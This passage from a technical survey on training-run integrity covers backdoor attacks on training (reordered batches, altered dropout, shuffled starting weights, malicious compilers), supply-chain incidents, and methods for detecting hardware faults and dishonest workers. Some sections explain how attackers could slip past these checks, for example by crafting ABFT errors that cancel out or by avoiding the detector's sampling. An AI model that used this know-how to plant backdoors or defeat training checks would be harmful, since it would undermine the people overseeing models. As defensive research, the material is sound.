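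A backdoor is harder to notice. Training uses only the gradient of a batch, so the attacker looks for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembles that of images with a trigger. Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 candidate batches at a time and used the closest match. The attack success rate depended heavily on the trigger and on what the attacker could see:

| Trigger and attacker's access | Batches of 32 | Batches of 128 |
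|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern, attacker can read the model | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| Flag-like pattern, attacker uses a substitute model | 56.3% | 68.1% |
| White lines, attacker can read the model | 33.9% | 21.8% |
| White lines, attacker uses a substitute model | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Trigger added to the training images | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Random guessing would give about 10%. The two figures in the paper's main comparison, 91% and 68%, come from different batch sizes, and results also varied widely between target classes. The method is therefore much less reliable than changing the loss code, at least with these triggers.

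The attacker can hide the code for this attack almost anywhere between the disk and the training program, including in the operating system or the storage software. An inspector would find every image and label genuine, but a record of which examples each step used could still expose the backdoor, because this version repeats some examples and leaves others out. The attacker spends the first epoch watching the data, which would leave little to reorder in a large language model's training, because these models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. To attack one, the attacker would need access to the stored data before training.

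### Tampering with random numbers and starting weights

Many networks train with dropout, which sets a randomly chosen share of a layer's activations to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes an attacker who chooses which activations to drop. The altered routine still drops the right number and rescales the rest correctly, so a log of its inputs and outputs contains no invalid values.

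Always dropping the largest activations stopped the models from learning almost entirely. A subtler version targeted one class on CIFAR-100. It reduced that class's precision (the share of images assigned to the class that really belong to it) from 81.7% to 47.1% with no loss of overall accuracy. This can go unnoticed because it affects few of the 10,000 test images, which are split evenly among 100 classes. If the model still recognises 80 of the targeted class's 100 images, the lower precision means that about 72 more images are wrongly assigned to that class, which reduces overall accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

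That attack requires both the training labels and the dropout code, and a dishonest employee of a cloud provider could get both. Cruder tampering does little damage. When Yuan and colleagues always dropped the first half of each batch, accuracy fell by only about three points. Many large language models are trained without dropout, so the attack doesn't apply to them.

In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) list attacks on random numbers used elsewhere in training, to split the data, choose the batches and set the starting weights. They found machine-learning libraries that took their seed, the number from which a generator computes all its output, from a fixed string or the system clock. An outsider might guess such a seed. Their tool, RNGGuard, finds calls to random functions in a library's code and replaces the insecure ones while the program runs.

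Statistical tests alone may not reveal that someone has tampered with a random number generator. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) changed one bit in every 64 that a common generator produced, and it still passed the standard tests from NIST, a US government agency. The change made a method for certifying a model's resistance to altered inputs wrong by a factor of up to 81. The attack targeted certification rather than training, but the same tests would be no better at detecting tampering in a generator used for training.

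An attacker can also hinder training by rearranging the random starting weights without changing their values, as *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) showed. Suppose the weights 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.6 are divided between two neurons that receive only positive inputs. If the first neuron gets both negative weights, its sum is negative and ReLU turns it into 0. The second neuron stays active, but the attacker gives it a negative weight in the next layer, so the neuron it feeds also outputs 0. Neurons that output 0 pass back no gradient, so they don't learn. A milder version of the attack, which left some neurons working, limited accuracy on a set of clothing images to about 50%, down from over 90%.

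The attack only rearranges the weights, so their mean, spread and histogram don't change. But anyone who checks their order can detect it. Even with 100 weights, a random shuffle would put the smaller half in one chosen block about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

Most people now fine-tune a downloaded model instead of starting from random weights, and that model may already contain a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data does not always remove it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports tests on language models that use software tools. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, a planted backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on one set of tasks and every time on another.

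### Compilers that change the model

A compiler translates a network's operations into fast code for a particular chip. The attacker in Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues' *ImpNet* (2022) controls the compiler, or the part of it that serves one kind of hardware. The compiler inserts a backdoor by adding a small check for a trigger to the finished program, without changing the weights. The attack succeeded every time and had no effect on clean inputs. For text, the trigger can be a particular spacing of the word "and" that doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would not find it. The dataset, the training run and the saved weights are clean, and compiling the model again with an uncompromised compiler removes the backdoor.

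Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor. Compilers rearrange sums to compute them faster, and computers round after each operation, so the compiled model's results differ very slightly from the original's. Chen, Peng and colleagues built models that exploit this difference in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025). Suppose an image with the trigger produces the value 0.500000 inside the original model and 0.500001 inside the compiled one. The attacker sets a threshold between the two values, so that a neuron switches on only in the compiled model, and trains the later layers to turn that signal into the attacker's chosen class.

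Across six models and three compilers, the trigger worked every time after compilation and no better than chance before it. On clean inputs, the compiled and uncompiled models always agreed. This attacker supplies the model and doesn't touch the compiler, so a buyer who checks the model before compiling it is checking a version in which the trigger doesn't yet work.

The same study searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and found "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the search began with inputs for which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so a tiny rounding difference can change which one it gives.

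In many runs, a compiler also translates the training step. A malicious compiler could presumably change the loss during that translation, with the same effect as altered loss code, but neither study tested this.

### What has happened in practice

The clearest public case of sabotaged training is at ByteDance. In October 2024, the company said that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and called reports of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated. It did not confirm that the interference had produced a backdoored model. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2019 lawsuit in which a startup alleged that Tencent's cloud service had made the startup's model worse.

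Most other known incidents involved theft. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a leading training library, used a package of the same name in its nightly test builds, and the installer installed the public copy instead. According to PyTorch's maintainers, the malicious package collected system details, SSH keys and other files and sent them to an outside server. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

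Attackers have also targeted Ray, a program that spreads computing jobs over many machines. By default, Ray accepted jobs without a password, because its developers expected users to keep it on a private network. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had broken into clusters open to the internet, mined cryptocurrency on them, and stolen passwords and access tokens. It described another mining campaign in November 2025. Such access would also have let the attackers alter models in training, but the documented harm was stolen computing time and credentials.

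Malicious packages and model files have followed the same pattern:

- In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a library for training image-recognition models.
- In 2025, researchers found model files on Hugging Face that ran hidden code when a user loaded them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites this incident, known as nullifAI, as a demonstration of the risk in pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data.
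- In March 2026, attackers published releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that stole passwords and cloud keys.

None of these cases proves that anyone altered a model, but they show that outsiders can run code where people train models, which is all the loss-code attack requires. Operators can notice a cryptocurrency miner from the electricity bill, but a good backdoor leaves no visible sign, so the lack of proven cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

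An attacker can also alter a model in order to steal data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that is downloaded with a model, finds secrets such as access keys in the fine-tuning data, and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger.

### Which ordinary controls stop which attack

| Attack | Control that stops it | What can still get through |
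|---|---|---|
| Changed loss or augmentation code | code review, then pinned versions | a bad version that the reviewer approved |
| Chosen data order | comparing the logged order with the one the seed should give | a seed that the attacker picked |
| Chosen dropout | repeating sampled steps from the logged seed with a trusted generator | tampering in steps that nobody repeats |
| Rearranged starting weights | generating them again from the seed | a backdoor in a downloaded model |
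| Malicious compiler | a pinned and signed compiler | a compiler that was bad when its maker signed it |
| Model that changes when compiled | accepting models only from trusted suppliers | a supplier who is dishonest or compromised |
| Replaced checkpoint | a signature checked at loading | a bad checkpoint from a compromised run |

Pinning means recording the exact version of each package along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. An installer that checked the hash would have rejected the fake torchtriton package. A signature shows who published a file but doesn't show that the file is harmless. The first malicious Ultralytics releases had genuine records of origin because the project's own build system produced them.

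Code review has to cover the data loader, the augmentation and the weight initialization as well as the loss. Even then, it can miss a backdoor. In one attack by Rance and colleagues, the backdoor is in the weights of a network that generates extra training images, and the code around it looks normal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose an automatic check for the loss code. The training program keeps a graph of the operations that produced the loss, and a trusted tool compares it with a signed copy at every step. A backdoor loss adds operations, so the graphs won't match. The check works only if the attacker can't also change the tool.

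Separate permissions matter most against insiders like the one at ByteDance. A person who can submit training jobs shouldn't be able to change the shared libraries, approve their own code or overwrite other people's checkpoints. The training job also shouldn't have access to the key that signs checkpoints, because malicious code in the job could then sign any checkpoint. Blocking the job's outgoing internet connections would limit theft, though it wouldn't prevent a backdoor.

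Logging seeds and the order of training examples takes little storage, because a seed is a single number and the order is a list of numbers identifying the examples. Someone other than the person running the job should fix the seed in advance, since an attacker could otherwise try many seeds and keep one whose order helps the attack. The log should record the examples that actually reach the training program, because the storage software may have swapped them before they arrive.

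*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that saving a model in SafeTensors, a file format that holds only data, prevents code from running when a user loads the file but does not protect against malicious behaviour in the weights. Checking the weights can also miss tampering in the surrounding software. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), the attacker replaces the random number generator that an image-generating model uses and leaves the weights identical to the official release.

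A dishonest operator can bypass all of these controls by running something other than the reviewed code and forging the log to match. The customer then needs evidence that the operator can't forge, such as hardware attestation or a replay of some training steps on the customer's own machines.

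## How can a training run detect and undo a wrong computation?

Some checks monitor values that training already produces, such as the loss, and add almost no computation. The most thorough checks repeat the whole computation and compare the results, which could double the computation a run needs. Other checks use a property of matrix multiplication and fall between these two in both thoroughness and added computation. All of these checks miss some harmful errors. Published tests also tend to make recovery look easier than it is, because researchers switched off the injected fault before repeating a step, whereas a real defect would still be present.

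### Watching the loss and the gradients

Most training programs already check for infinities and NaNs. Very small gradients would round to zero in a 16-bit format such as FP16, so the program multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a large factor, then divides the gradients by that factor before the update. If the loss is infinity or NaN, the program skips the update and halves the factor.

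Tyagi and colleagues ran their simulations of a defective GPU with and without this check. In FP16, with faults in at least 5% of steps, the most common bad outcome without the check was a crash or divergence. With the check, it was a spike followed by recovery. But the check doesn't catch wrong numbers that are finite. Among the runs that finished, final perplexity was up to 600% above normal in FP16 and 400% in bfloat16. The check made such results rarer, but some extreme cases remained in FP16.

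An alarm on sudden jumps in the loss catches some finite errors. But the loss also jumps on healthy hardware, and Ma and colleagues found that it can look normal on a defective machine.

Altenbernd and colleagues look at the size of each update instead. For every group of weights, they compute the root mean square of the changes that AdamW makes, and they call the largest of these values R. The program raises an alarm if R changes between two steps by more than

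μ / (α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R during warm-up, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is how much the gradient's length before clipping has risen since the last step. At their chosen α of 0.05, the threshold is 20μ/√ΔG. If the gradient's length rises by 4, the threshold is 10μ, and if it rises by 10,000, the threshold is only 0.2μ. If the length stays the same or falls, ΔG counts as zero and the threshold is infinite, so the formula gives no alarm however much R changes. A separate rule flags any gradient whose length is infinite or NaN.

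The program repeated the step after every alarm. With this repair, the models in the longest runs, which had a fault about every 100 steps, ended with the same loss as the same models trained without faults. The check slowed training by only 0.5% to 1% and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. The test was favourable, though, because all the faults were in two multiplications of the backward pass where they do the most harm, and in exponent bits that produce large errors.

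On a cluster, each worker could run this check on its own gradients, which would identify the faulty GPU before its error reached the others. But false alarms from thousands of workers would add up. Checking the averaged gradient avoids this buildup but doesn't show which GPU is at fault. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so they tested neither arrangement.

An earlier method, published by Yi He and colleagues in 2023, also detects errors and then goes back to repeat the work. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, it reports an error whenever a gradient exceeds a bound. They object that this bound is hard to justify because gradients can also become extremely large in healthy language-model training. The method also repeats work after errors that would have done no harm.

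In *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads in HPC Systems*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a trained detector, LLMFT, instead of a formula. As Xia and colleagues describe it, the detector takes hand-chosen features of the training run as input. Such a detector can combine several weak signals, but it can't find an error that doesn't affect those features.

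### Checking a multiplication through its sums

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks the arithmetic itself. Before a program multiplies two matrices, it can work out what each row and column of the result should add up to. For example, if A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, the product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, so the columns of the product must add up to 62 and 72. Similarly, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two numbers gives 41 and 93 for the rows of the product. Now suppose that a faulty multiplier turns the 50 into 58:

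| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Only row 2 and column 2 have the wrong sum, so the error is where they cross. Both sums are 8 too high, so the right value is 58 − 8 = 50. If the fault had produced infinity, this subtraction wouldn't work, but the program could still recover the entry by subtracting the rest of the column from its expected sum, which gives 72 − 22 = 50.

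Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, and the checks take about 6n². With n = 4,096, the checks add only 0.15% more arithmetic, although reading the matrices from memory again takes extra time. The bigger limitation is that the checks miss an entry of B that was already wrong before they began, because the expected sums contain the same mistake. Altenbernd and colleagues also point out that ABFT doesn't extend easily to non-linear operations, which have no comparable sums.

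Rounding causes another problem, because two correct ways of computing the same sum rarely agree exactly. The program therefore needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues raised an alarm if the largest entry of |Cw − A(Bw)| exceeded

k · u · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖

Here C is the computed product and w is a column of ones, so Cw contains the actual row sums and A(Bw) the expected ones. Each entry of C is a sum of k products, u is the relative rounding error of the number format, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. In the example, k = 2, ‖A‖ = 7 and ‖B‖ = 15. The tolerance is about 0.00003 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1.6 in bfloat16, so in bfloat16 the check would miss an error of 1.

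The mathematics behind this rule requires k · u to be at most 0.01. With k = 4,096, it is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 32 in bfloat16. When Ma and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines. (A tolerance that loose should hide errors rather than cause alarms, so their program may have measured the size of the matrices differently.)

In 32-bit arithmetic, the check raised frequent alarms on only one of Ma and colleagues' defective machines. They suggest that the errors on the others were too small to exceed the tolerance or occurred outside matrix multiplication. The extra work may also have lowered the load on the chips, so that they made fewer errors, or 32-bit tests may exercise different circuits. The machine with the frequent alarms had rarely made errors in bfloat16, and some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed only in formats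 other than 16-bit ones.

ByteDance's production detector deals with rounding in two stages. A GPU's matrix circuits add up products at high precision even when the inputs have only 16 bits, and Lei and colleagues use this to compute sums in which rounding obscures fewer faults. After an alarm, the run continues, and the program saves what it needs to repeat the suspicious computation later, when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for other GPUs. It reports a fault only if the two results differ in even one bit. The check can therefore be sensitive, since a false alarm mostly uses time when the GPU would have been idle.

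*ATTNChecker* (2024), by Liang, Li and colleagues, applies ABFT to attention and corrects errors immediately. They report that its recovery overhead is up to 49 times lower than that of traditional methods such as returning to a checkpoint. But it handles only extreme errors and leaves most of the model outside attention unprotected.

### Computing everything twice

Duplicate execution works for any operation and any size of error. The program performs each operation twice and compares the results, which requires that healthy hardware always gives exactly the same answer. The obstacle is that this roughly doubles the amount of computation.

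*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of running operations twice to check them by using work that many runs already repeat. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many runs discard them and recompute them when needed. (This is called activation checkpointing, although it is unrelated to the checkpoints from which a run resumes.) Since the forward pass already runs twice, the program only has to compare the results. Other operations, including those of the backward pass, still have to be repeated, and SpareTrain postpones the repeats until the GPU would otherwise be idle.

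On up to 32 H200 GPUs, Park and colleagues report an overhead of 3% to 14% compared with unprotected training, and throughput 12% to 35% higher than with naive duplication. Even naive duplication therefore took at most about 54% longer than unprotected training, perhaps because a step also includes communication and waiting, which don't need repeating.

Over the 54 days of Llama 3 training, even a 3% overhead would take about 620,000 GPU hours, compared with about 180,000 for the 0.86% overhead of ByteDance's detector. The method with the higher overhead provides complete coverage, while ByteDance's detector checks only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

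### Protecting only the most sensitive parts

Xia and colleagues propose TrainSDC, a method that computes attention's queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results. They chose the queries and keys because faults there did the most lasting damage in their experiments.

For the rest of the forward pass, a "residual gain guard" measures how much the numbers grow or shrink as they pass through attention and the MLP in four selected layers. All the workers have the same weights, so the change should be similar on each of them. The guard compares each worker with the median of the others. It raises an alarm if one worker's deviation is at least 2.5 times the largest in recent steps and in a fault-free calibration run, and also clearly exceeds every other worker's. After an alarm, the program throws away the gradients and repeats the step.

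For the backward pass, the program multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. FP16 training uses the same scaling for small gradients, but here it is meant to change the effect of a bit flip. A gradient value of 2⁻²⁵ has the exponent code 102, or 01100110 in binary. Flipping exponent bit 4 from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 65,536. After scaling, the value is 2⁻¹⁰ and its code is 01110101. Bit 4 is now 1, so flipping it makes the value smaller.

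Scaling doesn't protect this number against a flip in its top bit, which is still 0. It can also make a larger gradient more vulnerable in some bit positions. For example, a gradient of 2⁻¹⁰ gains a 1 in the top bit but loses the 1s in the three bits below it. The best factor therefore depends on how large the gradients are. Xia and colleagues found that, on saved checkpoints of the public model Pythia-1B, 2¹⁵ was close to the best choice from step 4,000 to step 78,000, and 2¹³ after that.

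They tested the method on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from random weights on six GPUs. In each run of 814 steps, they injected a fault at almost every step and corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers each time. They also ran the rival methods themselves. In the table, the figure before each slash is for Llama and the one after it is for Qwen:

| Method | Slowdown | Extra final loss, 10 wrong numbers | Extra final loss, 100,000 wrong numbers |
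|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 0.0172 / 0.0230 | both runs diverged |
| Alarm on loss spikes | about 0 | 0.0172 / 0.0217 | 0.115 / 0.125 |
| Check for infinity and NaN | about 0 | 0.0172 / 0.0230 | 0.118 / 0.127 |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65% / 36.7% | 0.0175 / 0.0210 | 0.107 / 0.126 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1% / 11.2% | 0.0108 / 0.0139 | 0.0054 / 0.0038 |
| LLMFT | 13.5% / 5.62% | 0.0168 / 0.0217 | 0.0943 / 0.105 |
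| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | below 0.0001 for both | 0.0006 / 0.0006 |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Altenbernd and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 1% for their own method, not 11% or 12%. Xia and colleagues used LLMFT's detector through their own adapter and did not retrain the detector for these models. ATTNChecker protects only attention, while these faults occurred throughout the model. The low rankings of the loss-spike and NaN alarms are easier to trust because these checks are simple to implement. They prevented divergence from large faults but did almost nothing against small ones. The method of Altenbernd and colleagues also did better against large faults, which are easier to notice.

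TrainSDC gets its results without catching most of the faults. In a separate test with ten wrong numbers per fault, the guard alone caught 17 of 48 faults on Llama and 7 of 48 on Qwen. With 100,000 wrong numbers, it caught 41 and 32. In the full runs, the guard and the query-and-key check together caught 43% and 41% of the ten-number faults in the forward pass. They missed just as many faults in the attention scores when 100,000 numbers were wrong as when ten were, so they probably can't detect these faults. The program computes the scores from the queries and keys, immediately after the last step that it computes twice.

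Scaling provided most of the benefit against small faults. Scaling alone reduced Llama's extra loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003, while the query and key check alone reduced it only to 0.0169. Against large faults, scaling alone failed because infinities appeared, and the run needed all three parts.

The runs used six workers and had one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. At the same rate per worker, a run with 1,000 workers would have to repeat about one step in ten, which would add more overhead than the checks. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, so the method needs to be tested on a larger cluster.

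### Finding one bad GPU among thousands

A spike in the loss may show that something is wrong without showing which of 10,000 GPUs is responsible. When this happens at ByteDance, the system that Zheng and colleagues describe splits the copies of the model in half and gives both halves the same batch. On healthy hardware, the two halves produce identical results. Each copy is spread over several groups of GPUs that each hold some of the layers, and the system compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass from one group to the next. The first difference points to the group with the fault.

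This search slows the run by 3% and finishes within hours. The operators then remove the suspicious copy and continue training. Meanwhile, the system replays the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result until it finds the first wrong operation and the GPU that performed it.

An older ByteDance method, described by Lei and colleagues, works like the sums in ABFT. The system divides the machines in two ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and replays the same work on each group. The faulty machine is where the bad row and the bad column cross. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training, but that figure covers every kind of interruption. To locate the machine, the fault has to recur in both the row replay and the column replay. If a defective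 GPU shows its fault in one replay out of ten, both replays will catch it in only one attempt out of a hundred.

All these comparisons require deterministic training. Every run must use the same random numbers and add up gradients in the same order, or even healthy machines will produce different results. Zheng and colleagues found that making training deterministic changed the time per step by at most 0.01%, so operators have little reason to avoid it. Their system starts only after somebody notices an anomaly, so it complements a continuously running detector but doesn't replace it.

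### Repeating a step or going back to a checkpoint

If the alarm comes before the optimiser has changed the weights, the program can undo the error just by discarding the gradients and computing them again from the same batch. If a step takes ten seconds on 10,000 GPUs, repeating it uses about 28 GPU hours.

After the weights have changed, the usual remedy is to return to a checkpoint. If the run saves one every 500 steps, an error occurs on average 250 steps after the latest one, and repeating those steps costs about 7,000 GPU hours even if the alarm is immediate. A late alarm costs more, because newer checkpoints may contain the error as well. Zheng and colleagues estimate the cost for GPUs that visibly disturb the loss at different rates. The last two columns are shares of the cost of a full training run:

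| How often the error shows in the loss | Steps until it shows | Spoiled checkpoints | Cost of retraining | Cost of finding the GPU by replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every step | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% of steps | about 10 | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% of steps | about 100 | about 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% of steps | about 1,000 | at least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% of steps | about 10,000 | at least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

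The search figures assume the older replay method. Zheng and colleagues call their estimates optimistic, and the last retraining figure looks too low, since it matches the one above it despite ten times as many spoiled checkpoints. Still, the table shows why rare errors take so much computing to handle. In the last row, finding the faulty GPU would take almost three times as much computing as the whole training run.

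An operator also has to work out when the corruption began. Healthy machines can replay the stretch of training between two checkpoints and compare the result with the later checkpoint. But if the earlier checkpoint already contains the error, the replay will reproduce the later one exactly, so a match shows only that nothing went wrong in that stretch. To be sure that a checkpoint is clean, the operator has to verify every stretch since the last trusted checkpoint. This takes as much computing as repeating that training, although the stretches can run in parallel.

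Training often recovers from an isolated error by itself, so an operator who discovers that a GPU made a few errors weeks ago may do better to replace the GPU and continue than to return to an earlier checkpoint. The reason to go back is stronger if the error recurs or its effects are still visible in the loss.

### When the same chip repeats the error

Repeating a computation helps only if the second result is right. Altenbernd et al. and Xia et al. both switched off fault injection during the replay, so they measured how well a run recovers from a transient fault. But every incident that Lei et al. found in production came from a permanent defect.

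The risk depends on how often the GPU gets that particular computation wrong. The worst GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested made the error in every replay, so replaying the computation on that GPU can't reveal the error. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective GPU and estimated an error rate of two in a billion, so a second attempt on that GPU would almost certainly be right.

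Duplicate execution on one GPU therefore works well for rare errors but fails for constant ones. Stress tests find constant errors fairly easily, which makes this limitation less serious, but it may still bias the production data. Lei and colleagues report that none of the faults they found produced an error every time. If their detector repeats suspicious computations on the same GPU, it could not have confirmed a constant fault.

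Altenbernd and colleagues expect a replay to give a different result because a GPU doesn't always assign the same work to the same execution unit. But a large multiplication keeps most of the units busy, so the defective unit may spoil another part of the result. The two results then differ, which reveals the fault, but both are wrong, so the program needs another GPU to compute the right one.

Ma and colleagues propose adding one GPU worker that repeats the work of a different worker at each step and compares the gradients. They liken this to the checks Google ran on standby machines while training Gemini. In a run with 1,000 workers, the method adds 0.1% to the hardware but checks each worker only once in about 1,000 steps. On average, it would take about 1,000 steps to catch a worker that makes an error in every step, and about 100,000 steps, longer than many runs, to catch one that makes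 an error in 1% of steps.

Comparing results with stored correct answers also avoids the problem. The cloud provider that supplied the defective machines trains a small language model on each machine and compares the outputs with known values. ABFT offers some protection even on a single GPU, because it computes the expected and actual sums from different numbers, and a defective circuit is unlikely to get both wrong by the same amount.

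### What an attacker could get past these checks

An attacker can choose faults that these methods are unlikely to detect. Alarms on the loss, the gradients or the size of updates are the easiest to avoid, because a backdoor can leave all three looking normal. For example, the DeepVenom attacker could run the victim's detector during the rehearsal and drop any bit flip that triggers it.

ABFT misses a weight that changed in memory before the multiplication, because the expected sums also include the wrong weight. An attacker who can alter several results can also make the errors cancel. In the example above, changing the product from [[19, 22], [43, 50]] to [[27, 14], [35, 58]] leaves every row and column sum the same.

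Running a calculation twice makes it harder to disturb the calculation without being detected, especially when the program delays the second run, as SpareTrain does for some operations. But it doesn't detect a weight whose bits Rowhammer has already flipped.

If each worker has its own copy of the weights, comparing the copies can catch this attack. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023), cited by Altenbernd and colleagues, recommends comparing checksums of the weights and optimiser state across copies. A flip in one copy would show up as a mismatch, unless the attacker made the same flip in all of them. The comparison can't catch a wrong gradient that the workers have already averaged, because every copy then receives the same wrong update.

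A dishonest worker can send false gradients of ordinary size. The extra worker that Ma and colleagues propose would detect them if it happened to check the dishonest worker at a step with false gradients. The choice of which worker to check has to be unpredictable, or the dishonest worker can send correct gradients whenever it is due to be checked.

None of these methods detects a changed loss function or data loader, because every GPU runs the altered code correctly.

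## How can training be protected when the machines or their operator are not trusted?

If most of the workers in a run are honest, the training software can compare the workers' gradients and limit the influence of the dishonest ones. If one operator controls every machine, the customer has to repeat some of the work elsewhere, demand a mathematical proof that the training was done correctly, or rely on hardware designed to resist tampering by its owner.

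### When a few workers are dishonest

Suppose five workers send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 100 for the same weight. The mean is 20.8, so one worker has made the gradient about 20 times too large. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule such as the median, so a few wrong gradients have limited effect. It works the same way whether the 100 comes from an attacker or from a defective GPU. Researchers call workers that may send anything "Byzantine".

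The simplest rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of each weight's values, while the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both can withstand wrong values from just under half of the workers, according to *SpectralKrum* (2025).

Krum compares whole gradients instead. With n workers, of which up to f may be dishonest, it scores each gradient by its average squared distance to the n − f nearest gradients, counting itself. It then uses only the gradient with the lowest score. With f = 1 in the example, the two gradients of 1.0 score 0.005, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.015, and the gradient of 100 scores about 7,346. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients, so it wastes less of the honest workers' computation.

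Practitioners mostly prefer MultiKrum, but the first proof that it is robust came only from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They rate a rule by the largest value that an attacker can force on this ratio:

κ = (distance from the rule's output to the honest mean)² / (average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean)

No rule can limit κ once half of the workers are dishonest, because they can pose as the honest group. Below half, κ is at least f/(n − 2f). With 100 workers, that minimum is 0.125 for 10 dishonest workers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. A rule that "tolerates" 49 bad workers therefore keeps the error finite but not necessarily small. The formulas that Bareilles and colleagues derive give these results for 10 dishonest workers out of 100:

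| Rule | Worst-case κ | Worst error, as a multiple of the honest gradients' typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| MultiKrum, keeping 90 gradients | between 0.50 and 2.62 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Krum | between 1.20 and 6.56 | 1.1 to 2.6 |

### Wrong gradients that look normal

Because the guarantee depends on the honest workers' spread, a careful attacker stays within that spread. In an example from a proof by Bareilles and colleagues, ten workers, two of them dishonest, send gradients for one weight. Six honest workers send 0 and two send −1, so the honest mean is −0.25. The dishonest workers both send 0.99. MultiKrum keeps eight gradients and drops the two honest values of −1, because they are slightly further from the zeros than 0.99 is. The gradients it keeps average about +0.25, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

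*SpectralKrum* points out that an error can also be small for every weight but large overall. In the earlier example of a model with 100 million weights, a typical gradient entry was about 0.0001. If every entry is off by half that amount, the total error is half as long as the gradient itself.

Attackers can tune such errors to the rule in use. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), the dishonest workers send the most extreme value that the rule will still select. The paper concludes that such workers hurt a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning does. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack on the median and Krum that manipulates the inner product between the combined gradient and the true one. If that product is negative, the training step raises the loss.

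Robust rules work worst when honest workers hold different data. Suppose only one worker in five has any French text. For a weight that matters only in French, four workers send 0 and one sends 5. The mean is 1, but the median is 0 at every step, so the model never learns from the French text. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes simple problems in which averaging finds the best solution but the median and Krum do not, even when every worker is honest.

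A partial remedy is to average gradients in small random groups before applying the robust rule, as in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). The group averages differ less than the individual gradients, so rare data has more influence. But one dishonest worker can corrupt its whole group's average. If 5 of 100 workers are dishonest and each group has four members, up to 5 of the 25 groups are bad. The paper's proof for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the groups to be bad. Differences in workers' data are mainly a problem for projects that combine data from many owners, since random shuffling usually gives all the workers in a single company's training run similar data.

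These rules are also awkward to use in large runs. Krum compares every pair of workers, so with 1,000 workers it needs almost 500,000 comparisons per step. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) notes that Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of workers, while the median's grows in proportion to that number. Robust rules also need each worker's gradient separately, whereas ordinary averaging adds gradients together as they travel between machines. For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, 1,000 separate gradients take up two terabytes at every step.

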